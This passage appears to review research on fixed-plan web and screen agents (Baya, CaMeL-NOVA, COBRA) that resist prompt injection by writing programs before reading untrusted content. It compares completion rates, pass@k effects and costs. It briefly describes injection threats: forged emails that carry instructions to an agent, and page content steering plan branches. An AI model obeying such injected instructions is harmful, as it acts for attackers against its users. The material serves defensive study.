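A fixed-plan agent can do a task only if its planner can write the program before reading anything on the web. Piet and colleagues sort web tasks by whether this is possible and whether the program needs a model while it runs. They call the three classes "safe", "safe with influence" and "replan-needed":

| Class | Example | WebArena tasks |
|---|---|---|
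| Fully programmable | Add the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200 to the cart | 699 (81%) |
| Programmable with a quarantined model | Summarise the reviews of the best-rated headphones | 161 (19%) |
| Dependent on instructions found at run time | Read my emails and complete the action items in them | 0 |

A small change to a request can move it from one class to another. For example, the headphone program would not need a model if the user had not asked to skip pairs with reported defects.

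### How the WebArena figures came about

For each task, annotators asked whether someone could write a program for it using only the user's request and a description of the website's interface. They assumed that every site had a complete, typed and trusted interface. One annotator labelled all the tasks for a site, then all six reviewed the labels together and settled disagreements by discussion. This process didn't measure how often independent annotators would agree.

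No agent attempted any of the tasks, so the figures show which programs could exist if websites had the necessary interfaces. Piet and colleagues call them an upper bound.

The total of 860 is also higher than WebArena's own count of 812 tasks. Counting each of WebArena's 48 two-site tasks once per site would account for the difference exactly. Removing the duplicates could lower the middle class's share by a few percentage points, but the third class would still be empty.

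Some of the labels seem cautious. Piet and colleagues put a map task about the "Liberty Bell city" in the middle class because the agent needs to know that this means Philadelphia. But the planner is a language model, so before the run it could write "Philadelphia" into the program, where no web page could change it.

### When the instructions are in an email

Chow and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to find an email from their boss and do whatever it says. A fixed plan cannot support this task because the planner must write the program before reading the email, and the program depends on whether the boss wants, for example, a meeting room booked or an invoice paid. If the planner read the email first, anyone who could forge the boss's address, or whose message the boss had forwarded, could give the agent instructions.

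WebArena is unlikely to contain such tasks. Each task has an automatic check of the result, which is easiest to write when the request states the goal, and none of the six sites is an email service. AgentDojo does include email and chat, and many of its banking and Slack tasks required Fides's planner to read untrusted data before choosing an action. A fixed plan with enough branches could handle some of these, but not those where the data contains the instructions. The zero for WebArena is therefore weak evidence of how often real users make requests like this.

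A fixed plan could still do part of the task by having the quarantined model sort the boss's email into a few categories, with a branch for each type of request the planner anticipated. For anything else, Chow and colleagues would have the agent return control to the user, who could then write a new request. This is safe as long as the user reads the email critically, but it leaves them with much of the work they wanted to delegate.

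### Baya on 581 WebArena tasks

Chow and colleagues tested Baya on tasks from WebArena Verified, an audited revision of the WebArena benchmark. They excluded 42 tasks that were vague or infeasible and 31 that spanned several sites, which left 581. Baya completed an average of 77.8% of the tasks across three models. A reactive agent that could use both the browser and Baya's website interface completed 66.7%, and one with only the browser completed 55.1%.

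In this table, each cell gives Baya's completion rate, followed by that of the reactive agent with the interface:

| Site | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 154 | 92.9% / 77.3% | 85.1% / 75.3% | 72.1% / 72.1% |
| Shop | 171 | 71.3% / 50.3% | 74.3% / 70.8% | 62.0% / 69.0% |
| Shop administration | 150 | 81.3% / 64.7% | 70.7% / 86.0% | 78.7% / 89.3% |
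| Forum | 106 | 84.0% / 38.7% | 86.8% / 42.5% | 83.0% / 43.4% |

The reactive agent did better in three of the twelve settings, all on the shop's two sites. Chow and colleagues attribute this to tasks that are easier through a web page than through an API. To reorder an item, for example, a browser agent opens the order history and clicks "Reorder". Baya's program has to look up the customer, find the order, create a cart, add the item, enter the shipping and billing details, and submit the order, and any of these steps can fail.

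Baya's overall lead depends heavily on the forum. On the other three sites combined, Baya and the reactive agent each completed about 77% of tasks with Gemini 3.5 Flash. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the reactive agent completed 76% and Baya 71%. Baya kept a clear lead only with Claude Sonnet 4.6, completing 81% compared with the reactive agent's 64%.

It is also doubtful that fixing the plan in advance caused the improvement. Baya's planner runs inside a commercial coding tool (Claude Code, Antigravity or Codex), where the model can write a program, test it and revise it. The reactive agents called the same models directly and had to stop after 30 steps.

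An earlier version of Baya also fixed its plans in advance, but wrote them as JSON lists of API calls. It completed only 59% of the same tasks, fewer than the reactive agent with the interface. Writing and testing real code therefore seems to have contributed more than planning early. Code is particularly useful for combining many records. For example, one task is to find the contact details of the customer with the most cancellations, which requires going through several pages of tables.

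### CaMeL-NOVA on OSWorld

Agents that work from screenshots have no typed interface to plan with, and they complete fewer tasks. Foerster and colleagues first ran reactive agents on OSWorld, with one attempt per task and at most 15 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 tasks, excluding 30 that OSWorld cannot check automatically and counts as completed by default.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the quarantined model, CaMeL-NOVA completed 31 of those 109 tasks (28%) on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The five-attempt result is the source of the paper's claim that CaMeL-NOVA retains up to 57% of frontier models' performance.

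The comparison is unfair to both systems. CaMeL-NOVA had five attempts and the reactive agent had one. But the test used only tasks that the reactive agent had just completed, and it would probably fail some of them on a second run. The reactive agent also worked under a tight step limit and scored 37.7% overall, compared with its published score of 58.1% with 50 steps.

The paper also reports an improvement of up to 19% for small open-source models. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B on the whole benchmark, CaMeL-NOVA completed 29.0% of tasks within three attempts, while the reactive agent completed 24.4% in one. CaMeL-NOVA completed 22.0% on its first attempt, slightly fewer than the reactive agent. All three figures include the 30 default successes.

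The choice of quarantined model made little difference. CaMeL-NOVA completed between 65% and 68% of 60 tasks within five attempts with each of three quarantined models. The choice of planner mattered more. Foerster and colleagues compared nine planners on 17 tasks, and GPT-5 completed the most, with 12, followed by Grok-4 with 10. Weaker planners left out fallback branches or lacked a workable strategy for complicated programs.

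### Why several attempts flatter the figures

Researchers write "pass@*k*" for the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in *k* attempts. If an agent has a probability *p* of completing a particular task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.3, this is 30% for one attempt and 83% for five, even though the agent is equally reliable in both cases.

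Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that pass@*k* is an upper bound because it assumes that something can pick out the successful attempt. A script does this on a benchmark, but an ordinary user would have to check the results. Repeating a task that makes a payment could also send the payment more than once, up to five times with five attempts.

Extra attempts also help less if the planner keeps writing the same plan. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced very similar plans each time, so later attempts rarely succeeded where earlier ones had failed.

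### COBRA on OSWorld-MCP

Zingrillo and colleagues gave COBRA and the reactive agents the same number of attempts, up to five per task, with at most 20 steps in each. They used 361 tasks from OSWorld-MCP:

| Model that operates the screen | COBRA's planner | Reactive agent | COBRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GPT-5 | 85 (23.5%) | 133 (36.8%) |
| OpenCUA-7B | GPT-5 | 86 (23.8%) | 117 (32.4%) |
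| OpenCUA-32B | GPT-5 | 111 (30.7%) | 120 (33.2%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 152 (42.1%) | 92 (25.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 184 (51.0%) | 140 (38.8%) |

In the top three rows, GPT-5 plans for COBRA, while the reactive agent uses only a much weaker model. These rows show that a small model does better with a strong planner, and that the benefit shrinks as the small model improves. The bottom two rows better measure how much planning in advance reduces task completion, because in each row both agents use the same model. COBRA completed about three-quarters as many tasks as the reactive agent with Claude Sonnet 5, and about three-fifths as many with Kimi K2.5.

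With Claude Sonnet 5, COBRA fell behind the reactive agent mainly on tasks that depend on what is already in the files. It completed 14 of 47 spreadsheet tasks, compared with 35 for the reactive agent, and 16 of 93 tasks involving several programs, compared with 34. It did better than the reactive agent in the image editor GIMP and the code editor VS Code.

The results provide less evidence about performance on the web. Only 46 of the tasks use Chrome, and 21 of those concern browser settings. With Claude Sonnet 5, COBRA completed 15 of the 46 and the reactive agent completed 20. None of the websites had an approved site description, so COBRA checked only which sites the agent contacted. Tighter limits could block more legitimate actions.

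Zingrillo and colleagues also compare COBRA with CaMeL-NOVA on 86 tasks that the two benchmarks share. COBRA completed 36 and CaMeL-NOVA 22. Part of the difference may come from COBRA's extra attempts, since it had five, while the count of 22 matches the results that Foerster and colleagues reported after three.

### Merging five plans into one

Repeated attempts help because each new plan is based on different guesses about the starting state and the best route. COBRA can get some of this benefit in a single attempt by writing several plans and merging them before the run.

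The planner writes five candidates from the same request, each with a different emphasis:

- prefer named tools where they can complete the task
- avoid named tools and use the screen
- follow the usual menus
- check that each action is feasible before taking it
- verify progress after every step

A final call to the planner combines the plans into one program that keeps their different routes as branches. If a tool call fails, for example, the program can switch to the menus. No page content reaches the planner at any stage, so the merged plan gives the same control-flow guarantee as a single plan.

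With GPT-5 and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, merging raised the number of tasks completed on the first attempt from 78 (21.6%) to 105 (29.1%) out of 361. The 27 additional tasks were about half of the 55 that COBRA had completed only on a later attempt. Merging therefore provides some, but not all, of the benefit of repeated attempts. It is also more realistic for tasks with side effects, because the agent runs only one program.

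Merging probably also weakens security, because a program with more routes has more branches that page content can influence. COBRA's limits apply to every branch, but the planner has to write more of them correctly.

### Cost and delay

Chow and colleagues measured the average cost and delay per task, including planning, testing, running the program and any replanning after a failure:

| Agent | Tokens | Model cost | Time |
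|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive, browser only | 162,000 | $0.16 | 60 seconds |
| Reactive, browser and API | 673,000 | $0.34 | 87 seconds |
| Baya | 1,370,000 | $0.70 | 327 seconds |
| Untrusted Content Masking | 1,500,000 | $4.01 | 469 seconds |

Baya cost about twice as much as the reactive agent with the same interface and took almost four times as long. Most of that cost and time goes into writing and testing the program before Baya does anything on the website. Untrusted Content Masking ran only on GitLab and could take up to 120 steps, so its figures are not directly comparable.

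Baya could recover the cost by reusing programs. Let *C* be the cost of the first run, *r* the cost of each later run and *a* the cost of a reactive run. Over *n* runs, Baya is cheaper if

*C* + (*n* − 1)*r* < *na*.

Almost none of Baya's programs call a model when they run, so *r* is close to zero in model fees. With *C* at $0.70, Baya becomes cheaper than the reactive agent with the interface on the third run, and cheaper than the one with only the browser on the fifth. Chow and colleagues did not test this kind of reuse. Reuse would suit a task such as a weekly sales report, where only the dates change, but not a one-off request. A change to the website could also break the saved program.

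These costs also exclude the work of building and maintaining an interface for each site. Reactive agents don't need that work, which helps explain why they are so common. Piet and colleagues describe existing web agents as largely reactive, and their examples include OpenAI's 2025 computer-using agent and the open-source Browser-use. They advocate fixed plans but prefer reactive agents for websites that change often, open-ended exploration and tasks that span many sites.

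For screen agents, token use depends mainly on how often the planner runs. CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version based on Fides completed a similar share of tasks but used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the full history to the planner before every step.

COBRA with GPT-5 and UI-TARS-1.5-7B cost $0.33 per task in API fees, not counting the computer that ran the smaller model. With merged plans, the cost rose to $0.59. Using Claude Sonnet 5 for both roles cost $0.63, compared with $0.29 for the reactive agent. However, COBRA's figure covers all of its attempts at a task, while the reactive agent's covers only one, so COBRA's extra cost per attempt is less than the $0.34 difference.
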